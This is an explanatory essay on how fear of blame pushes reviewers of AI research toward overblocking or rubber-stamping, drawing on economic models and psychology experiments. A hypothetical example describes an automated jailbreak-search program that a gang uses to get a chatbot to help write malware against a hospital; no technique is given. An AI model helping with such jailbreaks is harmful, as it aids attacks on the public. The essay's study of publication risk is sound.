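# Blame and the Incentives of Reviewers Who Vet AI Research for Hazards Before Publication

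## What a hazard reviewer decides and which mistakes are seen

Hazard review is a check, before publication, of whether a piece of research could help someone cause serious harm. Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) review their own staff's papers this way. Reviewers can make two mistakes: they can clear a paper that does more harm than good, or hold back one that would have done more good than harm. If a published paper helps a criminal, outsiders can trace the decision to whoever approved it, but they have little chance of noticing a useful paper that was never published. Reviewers who worry about blame may therefore block too much. But their colleagues want to publish, their managers want publicity, and nearly all the papers they see are harmless, and any of these could make them approve papers too easily. Too much caution can also do harm, because some AI research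 is about making AI safer, and blocking it may leave people worse protected.

Reviewers look for information hazards. The philosopher Bostrom (2011) introduced the term in *Information Hazards*, defining it as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His examples include data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and bare ideas, such as the knowledge that a fission bomb is possible, which already helps a capable builder. He also described attention hazards, in which drawing attention to public information does harm by saving an adversary the work of searching. A reviewer therefore can't clear a paper just because its contents are already public. Blocking a paper is also risky, since an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having.

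Publication can also help the people who defend against misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) described factors that determine whether it helps attackers or defenders more, including whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would find the same thing independently. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, but they argued that nobody can assume the same of AI research. One reason is that a software flaw usually has an owner who can repair it, which is not true of people's tendency to be fooled by realistic fake video.

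### Who reviews, and what they can choose

Outsiders know little about who does this work. Companies with internal reviews rarely publish the details, according to Partnership on AI's 2021 white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. Proposals are easier to find. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommended that each leading AI company set up a board with at least one member each from its technical safety team, its governance team (which works on long-term policy questions) and its security team. Under their proposal, five volunteers receive a paper, read the abstract, skim the relevant sections and exempt the paper if it plainly needs no review. Otherwise they read it in full, consider the consequences of sharing it, and write a recommendation to the company's leaders.

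They expected a light load. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and they guessed that a board would send only 3 to 10 decisions on papers and models to full review. They left each company to choose whether the board's decisions bind its leaders or are only advice. If the board only advises, it can share blame with the manager who took its advice. Companies may also appoint lawyers, communications staff and research managers to the board, whose jobs give them concerns other than public safety.

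Reviewers can publish a paper as it stands, edit it, delay it, share it with vetted people only, or block it. Editing might mean describing a result without releasing the code, or releasing a weaker version of a model. Partnership on AI lists several kinds of delay, including waiting until a safeguard exists, until a date fixed in advance, or until another group is about to publish similar work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a ladder with four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Even at the delayed level, the organisation announces at once that the work exists and why it is holding the work back, and the ladder does not include silent, permanent blocking.

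The middle options make both mistakes less severe, but either can still happen. A company can cut too little from a paper, so that a clever student can rebuild the dangerous part, or cut so much that no reader can check the result.

### One paper, two mistakes

Suppose a team at an AI company writes a paper about a program it built to search for requests that make chatbots ignore their safety rules, and the program works on chatbots from many companies. Developers could use it to find and repair weak points in their own products, but criminals could use it to exploit those weak points. The reviewer has two weeks to assess the paper, and nobody can tell her which group will benefit more.

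Suppose she clears the paper in March and criminals turn out to gain more. In July a gang uses the program to make a commercial chatbot help with malicious software, which shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital notices within minutes. Weeks later, investigators find the program on a seized laptop and recognise it from the public paper, which carries a date, the company's name and a list of authors. Reporters ask the company who approved it, and managers find the reviewer's name in the file. Patients and politicians blame the company, and the company can blame one employee. Her mistake is a harmful release, which means clearing research that then does more harm than good.

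Now suppose that publishing the paper would have helped developers more than attackers, but the reviewer blocks it in March. No developer learns of the weakness. The gang finds a similar trick by trial and error, and in July it shuts down the same hospital. Investigators look into the gang's methods and find nothing that leads to an unpublished manuscript at another company. The public blames the gang, and perhaps the firm that sells the chatbot. The reviewer may read about the hospital and never connect it with her decision. Her mistake is a needless block, which means stopping, delaying or cutting research that would have done more good than harm.

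Authors whose paper is needlessly blocked hear of it the same day and may work near the reviewer, but they lack proof that the block was needless. They would have to show what readers would have done with a paper no one read, and their employment contracts may forbid them to show it to outsiders who could judge. Their best chance comes if another group publishes the same result and no harm follows, but by then they have lost the credit. Partnership on AI lists the fear of being overtaken during review among researchers' reasons for keeping quiet about risks. It also suggests that researchers imagine looking back in a year and regretting publication, then imagine regretting the decision not to publish. This is a good exercise, but later events will usually show only whether a decision to publish was a mistake.

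Blame for a needless block tends to come early, from a few people with a personal interest and weak evidence, while blame for a harmful release comes late, from many people with documents. The blame asymmetry is the difference between the amounts of blame a reviewer expects for these two mistakes, and most people first guess that it favours blocking.

That guess could be wrong for a particular reviewer, who may worry less about a scandal that might never happen than about annoying their boss now. Wasil and colleagues worried that a board member who knows the company's leaders are excited about a paper may expect retaliation for advising against it, whether or not that expectation is correct. The hospital story also makes the investigators' job easier than it would be in reality. Attackers don't disclose which papers they used, and a paper that saves a thousand attackers a week of work each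 may never come up in any inquiry. Some harmful releases therefore go as unnoticed as needless blocks. Others draw more blame than they deserve, when the attackers would have found the method anyway.

Wasil and colleagues point out that an organisation can release withheld information later but can't take back what it has released. Even a reviewer who could never be blamed would therefore have reason to lean towards waiting. That reason is weaker if nobody reconsiders the decision, because a block is then permanent in practice. Navaie would require every restriction to carry a date or condition for reconsidering it.

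### Overblocking and rubber-stamping

Single mistakes are unavoidable, so it is more useful to look at habits. Overblocking is a habit of blocking much more research than the balance of harm and benefit justifies. Partnership on AI describes the temptation to "err on the side of caution" with research that is in fact safe and useful. Rubber-stamping is a habit of approving research with little or no real scrutiny, and it can happen even when the review involves a lot of paperwork. Wasil and colleagues propose a questionnaire on catastrophic risks, but they concede that it achieves much less if researchers fill it in as a formality. One reviewer can have both habits, approving whatever looks routine and blocking whatever has an alarming title.

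When dangerous papers are rare, a reviewer's block rate is a poor measure of their judgement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 papers in every 1,000 are dangerous enough to block. A reviewer with perfect judgement blocks those 5, or 0.5%. A reviewer who blocks 5 papers at random has the same block rate, but has a more than 97% chance of approving every dangerous paper. At a company that publishes 50 papers a year, no dangerous paper arrives in roughly 78% of years. In those years, the perfect reviewer and one who approves everything unread would both block nothing.

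High rates are just as hard to interpret. A reviewer who blocks 50 of the 1,000 papers, including all 5 dangerous ones, is wrong about 45 of them. She may still be doing the right thing if the 5 would have been catastrophic and the other 45 were of modest use. Whether she is depends on whether the harms and benefits at stake justify her blocking threshold, the probability of harm above which she blocks a paper, and someone has to look at the papers to judge that.

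### Danger, embarrassment and competitors

Someone also has to look at the reasons for blocking a paper, because companies stop papers on grounds that have nothing to do with public safety. Hazard review exists to protect the public, but companies also block papers to protect their reputations or to avoid helping competitors. A paper showing that a company's own chatbot gives reckless medical advice would embarrass the company and protect patients, so blocking it for the sake of reputation may make the public less safe. Publishing a cheaper way of training a model may harm only the shareholders of the firm that invented it.

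Bostrom's term "information hazard" does not distinguish danger to the public from harm to a company, and was never meant to. His typology of information hazards includes enemy hazards, where information strengthens someone who threatens us, embarrassment hazards, and competitiveness hazards, of which the loss of intellectual property is a special case. A manager who calls a trade secret an information hazard is therefore using the term correctly, but misleads anyone who takes it to mean danger to the public.

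In practice, decisions to withhold research mix safety reasons with commercial ones. When OpenAI withheld the architecture of its model GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications. The board that Wasil and colleagues propose would weigh corporate interests alongside catastrophic risks. Partnership on AI found it hard to tell legitimate withholding from the protection of valuable technology, and on its project page it describes a hypothetical company that adopts an over-restrictive release policy and passes it off as social responsibility.

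A simple count of blocked papers is misleading because it combines blocks made for different reasons. A block to protect a trade secret isn't evidence of whether reviewers fear being blamed for harm. A block to avoid embarrassment does come from fear of blame, but for bad publicity, and would need a different remedy. Navaie's protocol begins to separate these motives by requiring the committee to write down who could misuse the withheld material, how, and on what scale. Those answers would be awkward to give for a trade secret, though a determined manager could probably do it.

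### What Partnership on AI asked for in 2021

The white paper followed two public trials. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages starting in 2019, and in 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Partnership on AI met with researchers, studied how biosecurity and cybersecurity handle risky findings, and made six recommendations. Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and should make it normal to discuss consequences. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors engage with consequences and send risky papers to a separate panel with a wider mix of expertise. That panel would first look for a safer way to publish, through redaction, staged release or restricted access.

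Partnership on AI asked the leaders of research organisations to review possible consequences early, while a project can still change course, and ideally to discuss their methods in public. The review could be anything from a formal approval process to regular conversation. It also asked leaders to commend researchers who identify risks because, according to its white paper, people keep quiet about the dangers of their own work for fear of losing funding, publications or their reputation. For the same reason, it warned the separate panels against relying only on the risks that authors themselves report, since authors would learn to report fewer. It called the recommendations a first step and conceded that badly run reviews could breed resentment, turn into box-ticking, or create a false sense of security.

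### Where evidence can come from

Whether reviewers lean towards blocking or approving papers is harder to establish than what they should do. Companies keep the review files private, dangerous papers are rare, and blocked papers stay unread, so nobody can just count the mistakes. Theoretical models can show when fear of blame would make reviewers block too much and when it would make them approve too much. Experiments and surveys can test whether people assign and respond to blame as those models assume.

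The long records of real decisions that put careers at stake come from gatekeepers other than AI hazard reviewers. Drug regulators are especially useful because a medicine that one country holds back is often on sale in another, where researchers can see what the patients who waited were missing. A blocked paper is not released elsewhere, so researchers can't make the same comparison. Secrecy officers, research ethics boards and the panels that review dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons) are closer to the subject because they rule on research and information, but their errors are harder to assess. None of them does quite the same job as a hazard reviewer at an AI company, who decides faster, with less data, and usually for an employer with a stake in the answer. Reports from inside those companies can show whether the comparison holds, as far as employers and employees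 choose to disclose anything.

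## Theoretical models of reviewers who want to avoid blame

Suppose that publishing a harmless paper brings a benefit B, publishing a harmful one does net harm H, and a particular paper is harmful with probability p. Publishing that paper brings an expected gain of (1 − p) × B and an expected loss of p × H, and blocking it brings neither. A reviewer who wants to serve the public should therefore block the paper when p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is when p > B/(B + H).

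Suppose that publishing a harmless paper does 1 unit of good and publishing a harmful one does 99 units of harm. The threshold for blocking a paper is then a 1% chance that it is harmful. A reviewer who follows this threshold will block ten papers that each have a 3% chance of being harmful, although there is only about a one in four chance that at least one of them is harmful.

Now suppose she reviews 200 papers for a laboratory. Of these, 150 have a 0.05% chance of being harmful, 40 have a 0.5% chance and 10 have a 3% chance. With these stakes, publishing a paper that has probability p of being harmful is worth 1 − 100p, so she should publish the 190 safer papers and block the other 10, for a total value of 162.5. Even then, there is a 24% chance that at least one published paper turns out to be harmful. A manager who treats every harmful release as proof of bad reviewing will sometimes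 punish a reviewer who made no error of judgement.

### Replacing harm with blame

A reviewer who cares only about blame makes the same calculation, but replaces H with the blame she expects for a harmful release and B with the blame she expects for a needless block. In each case, the expected blame is the chance that someone blames her multiplied by the penalty.

Suppose managers blame a reviewer called Ruth for 90% of harmful releases, with a penalty of 99, and for 10% of needless blocks, with a penalty of 1. The penalties match the damage to the public, so the only distortion is that a harmful release is nine times as likely to come to light as a needless block. Her expected blame is 89.1 for a harmful release and 0.1 for a needless block, so she blocks any paper whose chance of harm is above 0.1/89.2, or about 0.11%. She therefore blocks the 40 papers with a 0.5% chance of harm as well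 as the 10 riskiest. Publishing each of those extra 40 papers had an expected value of 0.5, so the public loses 20.

Tom faces different penalties. Authors protest whenever he blocks a paper, whether or not he was right, and each protest is a penalty of 1. Investigators trace a harmful release to him only 1% of the time, with a penalty of 50, so his expected penalty for releasing a paper is at most 0.5, even if he knows it is harmful. Because this is always less than the penalty for blocking, he clears every paper. The ten riskiest each do an expected 2 units of net harm, so the public again loses 20.

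| Papers | Chance of harm | Value of publishing each | Best decision | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.05% | 0.95 | Publish | Publishes | Publishes |
| 40 | 0.5% | 0.5 | Publish | Blocks | Publishes |
| 10 | 3% | −2 | Block | Blocks | Publishes |
| Total value | | | 162.5 | 142.5 | 142.5 |

The two losses are equal only because of the numbers in the example. If the ten riskiest papers had a 10% chance of harm instead of 3%, the loss from Tom's mistakes would be 90 and the loss from Ruth's would still be 20. If the middle group had 80 papers instead of 40, the loss from Ruth's mistakes would be 40 and the loss from Tom's would be 20.

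Tom's managers would have trouble noticing his mistakes. If the laboratory produces 200 papers a year, investigators would trace a harmful release to him about once every 170 years.

The example also shows that a reviewer who is blamed more for harmful releases than for needless blocks will overblock only if the asymmetry in blame is larger than the asymmetry in harm. Here the asymmetry in harm is 99 to 1, so the right threshold for blocking is a 1% chance of harm. Suppose managers discover both mistakes equally often and punish a harmful release 50 times as severely as a needless block. The reviewer's threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%, which is too lenient. This could easily happen when the possible harm is very large, because an employer can dismiss someone only once, while the damage a paper can do has no similar limit.

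### Looking incompetent

The models so far have assumed the penalties. Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) derives them from officials' concern for their reputations. Her officials care about making good decisions, but they also want professional peers or future employers to think they are able. Hilton used the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972 for regulators who keep firms quiet in the hope of getting a job in the industry. Leaver showed that officials may keep firms quiet even when no such job is on offer.

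In her model, a regulator decides whether to be tough on a firm by cutting its prices or generous by leaving them alone. The firm's costs are low or high with equal probability. The regulator should be tough if they are low and generous if they are high, but only the firm knows which is true. She receives a hint about the costs, which is more accurate if she is more able. She knows her own ability, but outsiders have to guess it from her decisions. The firm never prefers toughness to generosity. It announces in advance when it will reveal its true costs, and its best plan is to reveal them only after tough decisions.

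Suppose an able regulator's hint is right 90% of the time and a weaker regulator's 60%. Outsiders start by giving each regulator a 50% chance of being able. If everyone follows their hints, a tough decision that proves right raises this chance to 60%, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 20%. After a generous decision the firm says nothing, so it stays at 50%. An able regulator who is tough can expect to end up at 56% on average, so she is happy to be tough. A weaker one can expect 44%, so she can protect her reputation by being generous even when her hint suggests toughness.

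With these numbers, she starts to ignore her hint when being seen as certainly able rather than certainly weak is worth more to her than about 3.3 times the satisfaction of making one correct decision. Even then, she won't ignore it every time. If outsiders believed that weaker regulators were always generous, they would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and weaker regulators would then want to be tough. In Leaver's equilibrium, weaker regulators sometimes follow their hints and sometimes choose generosity regardless, so the firm gets generous treatment too often.

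The direction of the bias depends on which decisions draw complaints. If the firm revealed its costs only after generous decisions, weaker regulators would be too tough. If it always revealed them, or never did, there would be an equilibrium in which all regulators followed their hints. Applied to hazard review, this suggests that weaker reviewers will block too often, to hide their mistakes, if harmful releases come to light and needless blocks don't. If the reverse were true, they would approve too often. Exposing every mistake would leave them without a safe choice.

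Authors who protest don't fit the model well, however. Leaver's firm hurts the regulator by proving that she was wrong, but authors whose paper was blocked usually can't prove that the reviewer was wrong. Outsiders who reasoned as Leaver's do would ignore their protests. If protests lead reviewers to approve too much, it is probably because protests are unpleasant or the authors have influential friends, which is Tom's problem and has little to do with his reputation for good judgement.

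Leaver tested her model on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Commissioners with short terms must think about their next job sooner, so they should worry more about their reputation and be less willing to open a price review when a utility's costs fall. She compared this with the theory of regulatory capture, in which firms buy favours from officials. That theory predicts fewer reviews under long terms, because a firm and a commissioner then have time to build trust.

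Leaver's data covered 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed the length of commissioners' terms, and the average term in those states fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. The share of utilities facing a new review fell from 63.6% to 4.6% in those states and from 57.1% to 24.5% in states that kept long terms. With controls for other differences, moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the probability of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for utilities whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most. An extra year was also associated with household prices about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver converts this into $20 a year per household, but she assumes a household uses nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which looks too high for electricity alone.

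These results are good evidence against simple capture but weaker evidence for minimal squawk, because commissioners who serve longer may just get better at running reviews. Leaver replies that reviews became less common immediately after states shortened terms, when the commissioners had lost none of their experience. Her records also often omit whether the firm or the commission asked for the review, although the lower prices suggest that firms' requests for increases weren't driving the result. Leaver has no measure of ability, so she can't test whether weaker commissioners were the ones avoiding criticism.

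### People who gain from a mistake don't complain

Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, started from the observation that supervisors often learn about an official's mistakes from complaints, but someone who benefits from a mistake has no reason to report it. A man will probably complain if a police officer wrongly arrests him, but he will keep quiet if she wrongly lets him go.

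Suppose an official's judgement is right 80% of the time, her supervisor investigates every complaint, and she is penalized whenever her supervisor finds a mistake. If she refuses a request because she believes she should, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong, in which case the applicant complains and she is penalized. If she approves it instead, there is an 80% chance that she is wrong, but no one complains, so she is penalized only if the supervisor happens to check. She will therefore refuse only if the supervisor checks at least 25% of the approvals that no one has complained about.

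A supervisor who weighs the cost of each check against the chance of finding a mistake will check too few approvals to keep the official honest. In the case Prendergast works through, where the cost of checking rises with the square of how often the supervisor checks, the supervisor would check only 20% of uncontested approvals, so the official gives in to avoid complaints. The supervisor can restore honesty by checking more approvals and ignoring some complaints, including valid ones. If the official is right 80% of the time, the best combination is to check about 24% of uncontested approvals and investigate about 95% of complaints. If the official's judgement is only slightly better than guessing, the supervisor has to ignore about 30% of complaints. Prendergast also found that letting officials take longer than would otherwise be efficient can help, because an official who is surer of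 her decision worries less about defending it.

In hazard review, authors take the place of the applicants. They will complain if their own useful paper is blocked but not if their own harmful one is approved, so a manager who hears about reviewers' work mainly from authors will give reviewers a reason to approve. Unlike with a refused benefit, most of the people who lose from a needless block are readers who don't know the paper exists. Authors complain on these readers' behalf only to the extent that the two groups' interests coincide.

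The model depends on complaints being informative. Prendergast assumes that complaining takes a little trouble, so people do it only when the official was wrong. He notes that if complaining were easy enough, everyone refused would complain, and a complaint would then reveal nothing. Authors may well protest against every block. A sensible manager would ignore those protests, but one who wants a quiet life might hold them all against the reviewer, as Tom's managers do.

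Some evidence suggests that officials respond to complaints in this way. *Drive and Wave*, a study of the Los Angeles police after the Rampart scandal, compared periods of stronger and weaker formal oversight. Arrests per crime fell by 40% after oversight increased in 1998 and returned to their original level after it was relaxed in late 2002. Arrests for drug offences and prostitution, which rarely have a victim who reports them, fell by almost 50%. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which did not go through the same changes, showed no such pattern, even in stations surrounded by areas the city police patrolled. Some of the missing arrests may have been bad ones, which the stronger oversight was supposed to prevent. But the timing and the comparison with the Sheriff's Department make the fall hard to explain unless officers were responding to oversight.

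### Releasing a little to limit criticism

Ruth and Tom choose between publishing and blocking. Real reviewers can also delay a paper, cut it or restrict who sees it, and *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) shows why fear of criticism might make these options attractive. Malladi's regulator has no idea how likely an innovation is to be harmful. She knows only that the truth will eventually come out and that critics will compare what she did with what she should have done. She chooses how much of the market to open to the product, or how long to delay it, to minimize the worst criticism she could face.

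If she releases a share y of a paper, critics blame her for y × H if it is harmful and for the missing part, (1 − y) × B, if it is harmless. She minimizes the worst blame she could face by making these equal, which gives y = B/(B + H). This is the same expression as the blocking threshold, but here it is the share of the paper to release. With B = 1 and H = 99, she would release every paper to 1% of its readers, however safe it looked. The worst blame she could face would be 0.99, compared with 1 if she blocked the paper completely. If she reviewed the 200 papers this way, and if harm and benefit both grew in proportion to the number of readers, their total value would be about 1.4 instead of 162.5.

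Malladi shows that a regulator who cared about the product's quality and not about criticism would approve it fully or reject it outright, whether she judged it by its average quality or by the worst it could be. Both she and a regulator who wants to avoid criticism have reason to delay while new evidence arrives, but only the second has reason to delay when nobody is gathering any. Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, whose team was ready to recommend a new insulin after four months. According to Miller, his supervisor refused because people would say they had rushed it if anything went wrong later.

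Two of Malladi's assumptions are doubtful for research papers. A medicine sold in one district stays mostly in that district, but a paper shown to a few people can spread to everyone. The model also assumes the truth comes out even if the regulator blocks the product, as it might when another country approves the same drug. If no one ever discovers what a blocked paper was worth, the regulator is criticized only for harmful releases and never for needless blocks, so its best choice is to release nothing.

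### The cost of reading carefully

Reviewing also takes effort, which makes it especially hard to motivate reviewers to check for rare hazards. Suppose a careful reading takes a reviewer a day and always reveals whether a paper is harmful. If a paper has a 0.05% chance of being harmful, the reading will prevent a harmful release once in 2,000 times. If she could instead approve the paper unread, she will read it only if the penalty for a harmful release is at least as bad as 2,000 days of work, assuming she is always caught. If investigators trace only 1% of harmful releases, the penalty would have to be at least as bad as 200,000 days of work, which no employer can impose.

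Reviewers who want to save effort will make whichever decision is safest for them without reading the paper, and that isn't always approval. Suppose a reviewer, Ruth, counts the effort of a careful reading as a loss of 0.2 units. For the public, reading one of the 40 medium-risk papers is worth 0.495, because it prevents a harmful release, and reading one of the 10 riskiest is worth 0.97, because nearly all of them could then go ahead. Someone should therefore read all 50. But Ruth can block them unread at an expected loss of less than 0.1 each, and approve the other 150 unread at an expected loss of about 0.045 each. She is too careless because she reads nothing, and also too strict because she blocks papers that a careful reading would have cleared.

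Tom also reads nothing, and reading wouldn't change his decisions. Even if he found that a paper was certainly harmful, he would clear it, because his penalty would be 1 for blocking it and 0.5 for clearing it. Making his reviews more thorough would therefore achieve nothing until the penalties changed.

Prendergast's supervisors face a similar choice. If extra effort makes an official only slightly more accurate, the supervisor doesn't try to induce it, because the gain isn't worth distorting the checks. In one of his examples, where the two possible states are equally likely, the effort is almost no burden, but the supervisor still doesn't induce it unless it raises the official's accuracy from 50% to more than 53%. In the 200-paper laboratory, a reviewer who approves everything unread is already right 99.7% of the time, so effort can barely improve that figure, even though the remaining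 mistakes are the ones that matter.

### Publication can't be undone

Wasil and colleagues point out that a company can't take back a published paper. This doesn't by itself change the threshold, because H already includes all the harm that the paper will ever do. It matters when the reviewer would learn something by waiting.

Suppose a harmless paper loses 10% of its value if it is delayed a year, and the reviewer will know by then whether a paper is harmful. If a paper has a 0.5% chance of harm, publishing now is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth about 0.9, so she should wait. If the chance is 0.05%, waiting is still worth about 0.9 but publishing now is worth 0.95, so she should publish. The break-even probability is about 0.10%, almost the same as Ruth's 0.11%, so a reviewer who cared only about the public would hold back the same 50 papers as Ruth.

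A year later, the public-spirited reviewer would publish 49 or 50 of the 50 papers, and the laboratory's total value would be about 187, more than the 162.5 that anyone could achieve without waiting. Ruth's papers would remain blocked. If the year brought no new information, the delay would waste 10% of each harmless paper's value. The permanence of publication can therefore justify holding a paper until expected evidence arrives, such as the result of a test of new safeguards. It doesn't justify an indefinite block, except for papers that are above the ordinary threshold anyway. The review dates that Navaie asks for would make it easier to tell a temporary hold from an indefinite block.

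Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a different argument for caution in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several laboratories have made the same dangerous discovery, and each wants to publish only if that would be good for the world. Each makes an honest estimate, but some estimates are too optimistic. The most optimistic laboratory publishes, which makes the discovery public whatever the others decided. The group therefore publishes too much, even though no laboratory acted selfishly or made a biased estimate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction, in which the winner tends to be the bidder who has overestimated the item's value.

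They illustrate it with an action whose true value is −1 and with estimates whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1. One laboratory acting alone would mistakenly publish about 16% of the time. With four laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. If the laboratories know their number, each can compensate by publishing only when its estimate is well above zero. When true values are also spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best cut-off is 0.54 for two laboratories and 1 for four. The laboratories could in principle share their reasoning instead, but with an information hazard that might mean spreading the information they are unsure about.

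This gives a reviewer a good reason, unrelated to blame, to be more cautious than her own estimate suggests. The reason is strongest when several groups probably have the same result and are withholding it, and it disappears once one of them has published. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is worse when an action is irreversible, but it exists in a milder form even for actions that people can undo.

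The same reasoning can favour publication. If every member of a group can stop an action alone, the most pessimistic member decides, and too little happens. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Suppose five reviewers in a company each have a veto, and a paper's true value is +1. With the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly stops it. A company that adds reviewers with vetoes will therefore block more good papers, even if every reviewer has sound motives. Each member of such a panel should be slower to block a paper than if they were deciding alone.

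Critics have questioned how often the curse matters in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't bear out their advice to avoid acting alone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer has flagged possible side effects, because many later stages can catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small risks of extreme harm, and he puts future AI in all three categories. The malaria example suggests that a hazard reviewer could usefully ask whether anyone after her could still catch a mistake, and in ordinary publication usually no one could.

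A company can separate justified caution from caution caused by blame by asking what would change the reviewer's mind. Justified caution should ease if another group publishes the same result, if a safeguard becomes available, or if the possible harm turns out to be smaller than expected. A reviewer who would clear a paper anonymously but block it under her own name is responding to blame. Her decision might still be right, since fear of blame could be correcting for too much optimism, but the risk to her career isn't a reason to block the paper.

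### When each model predicts overblocking or rubber-stamping

These models all treat the set of submitted papers as fixed, whereas Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval lets firms choose when to submit. In the fixed-submission models, the direction of the error depends on the conditions in the table below. The first row uses the 99 to 1 ratio from the 200-paper example, and the last row describes errors that can happen without any blame.

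| Model | Too much blocking | Too much approval |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold formula | Expected blame for a harmful release is more than 99 times that for a needless block | It is less than 99 times, or every block has a cost regardless of merit |
| Leaver | Outsiders can prove harmful releases but not needless blocks, and reviewers care greatly about reputation | Authors can prove needless blocks, and harmful releases stay hidden |
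| Prendergast | Managers hear mainly from people whom publication has harmed | Managers hear mainly from authors and rarely check approvals |
| Malladi | The worst possible criticism for release is far larger than for delay | Critics can't trace harm but can see delay |
| Costly effort | Blocking unread is cheaper for the reviewer than reading | Approving unread is cheaper than reading |
| Unilateralist's curse | Any one of several reviewers can veto a good paper | Any one of several laboratories can publish a harmful one |

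Timing can move a reviewer from one column to the other, because blame for a harmful release comes late. Suppose Ruth expects to change jobs soon, so her chance of being blamed for a harmful release falls from 90% to 1%, while her chance of being blamed for a needless block stays at 10%. Her threshold for blocking a paper rises from 0.11% to about 9%, so she approves all 200 papers.

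## Experiments and surveys on blame and rare hazards

The models in the last section assume that people assign blame in certain patterns and that reviewers change their decisions to avoid it. Psychologists have tested several parts of this account, mostly on students and paid online participants, who risked nothing if they answered wrong.

### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. If people see publishing as an action and blocking as doing nothing, they will blame a reviewer more for a harmful release than for a needless block that harmed the public just as much.

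Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while his opponent orders it. John's intent and the opponent's stomach ache are the same in both. Of the students, 65% rated silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one student rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects a neighbour either by lying to the police or by saying nothing. 68% thought silence was less bad than lying, and nobody thought it was worse.

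Most of the students who condemned John more for speaking said he did more to cause the harm by speaking. When John stays silent, the opponent's own choice looks like the cause. The same reasoning might protect a hazard reviewer from blame for either mistake, because a criminal's choice always comes between her decision and the harm.

John also means to hurt someone, which a reviewer doesn't. Another of the experiments is closer to a reviewer's situation. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate treating and not treating a patient whose infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage. The treatment would remove that risk but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In a second version they swapped the two percentages. Averaged over both versions, participants rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. One who preferred doing nothing when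 it was riskier explained that if the treatment went wrong "the blame would be yours". But the bias changed few decisions, even though the two risks were close. Participants favoured the riskier option in only 13% of comparisons when it meant doing nothing, and in 2% when it meant treating.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans online. Each person read only one ending, so nobody could compare speaking with silence. Participants rated the harmful action as more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in one story and 0.47 in the other. If we paired a random reader of each ending, the one who read about the action would give the harsher rating about 62% of the time. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found the same average gap of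 0.45. The margin of error was wide (0.14 to 0.77), and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions.

People may still choose to do nothing because they expect others to judge it more kindly. *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) tested this with a game in which one player could take another's money either by acting or by letting time run out. Players let time run out more often when a third person had the power to punish them. The game is closer to a reviewer's situation than the stories are, since the players had real money at stake and a real penalty to avoid.

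### How much extra weight people give to harm from acting

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, measured the bias by how many vaccine deaths people would accept. They asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children. Anyone who wanted the fewest deaths would accept the vaccine as long as it killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. But 23% of the students said the government should not require it if it carried any risk, and only 9% would accept a risk of 9 or more in 10,000. When Ritov and Baron added that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted the maximum risk. If this carries over to hazard review, people should be more forgiving of a harmful release when attackers would have found the method without the paper.

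In a second experiment, participants would on average vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed up to about 5.5 children for every 10 the disease would have killed, as if a death from the vaccine counted 1.8 times as much as a death from the disease. In the 200-paper laboratory from the last section, the right threshold for blocking a paper was a 1% chance of harm. A reviewer who multiplied the harm from publishing by 1.8 would use a threshold of about 0.55%, but she would still make the right decision on every paper.

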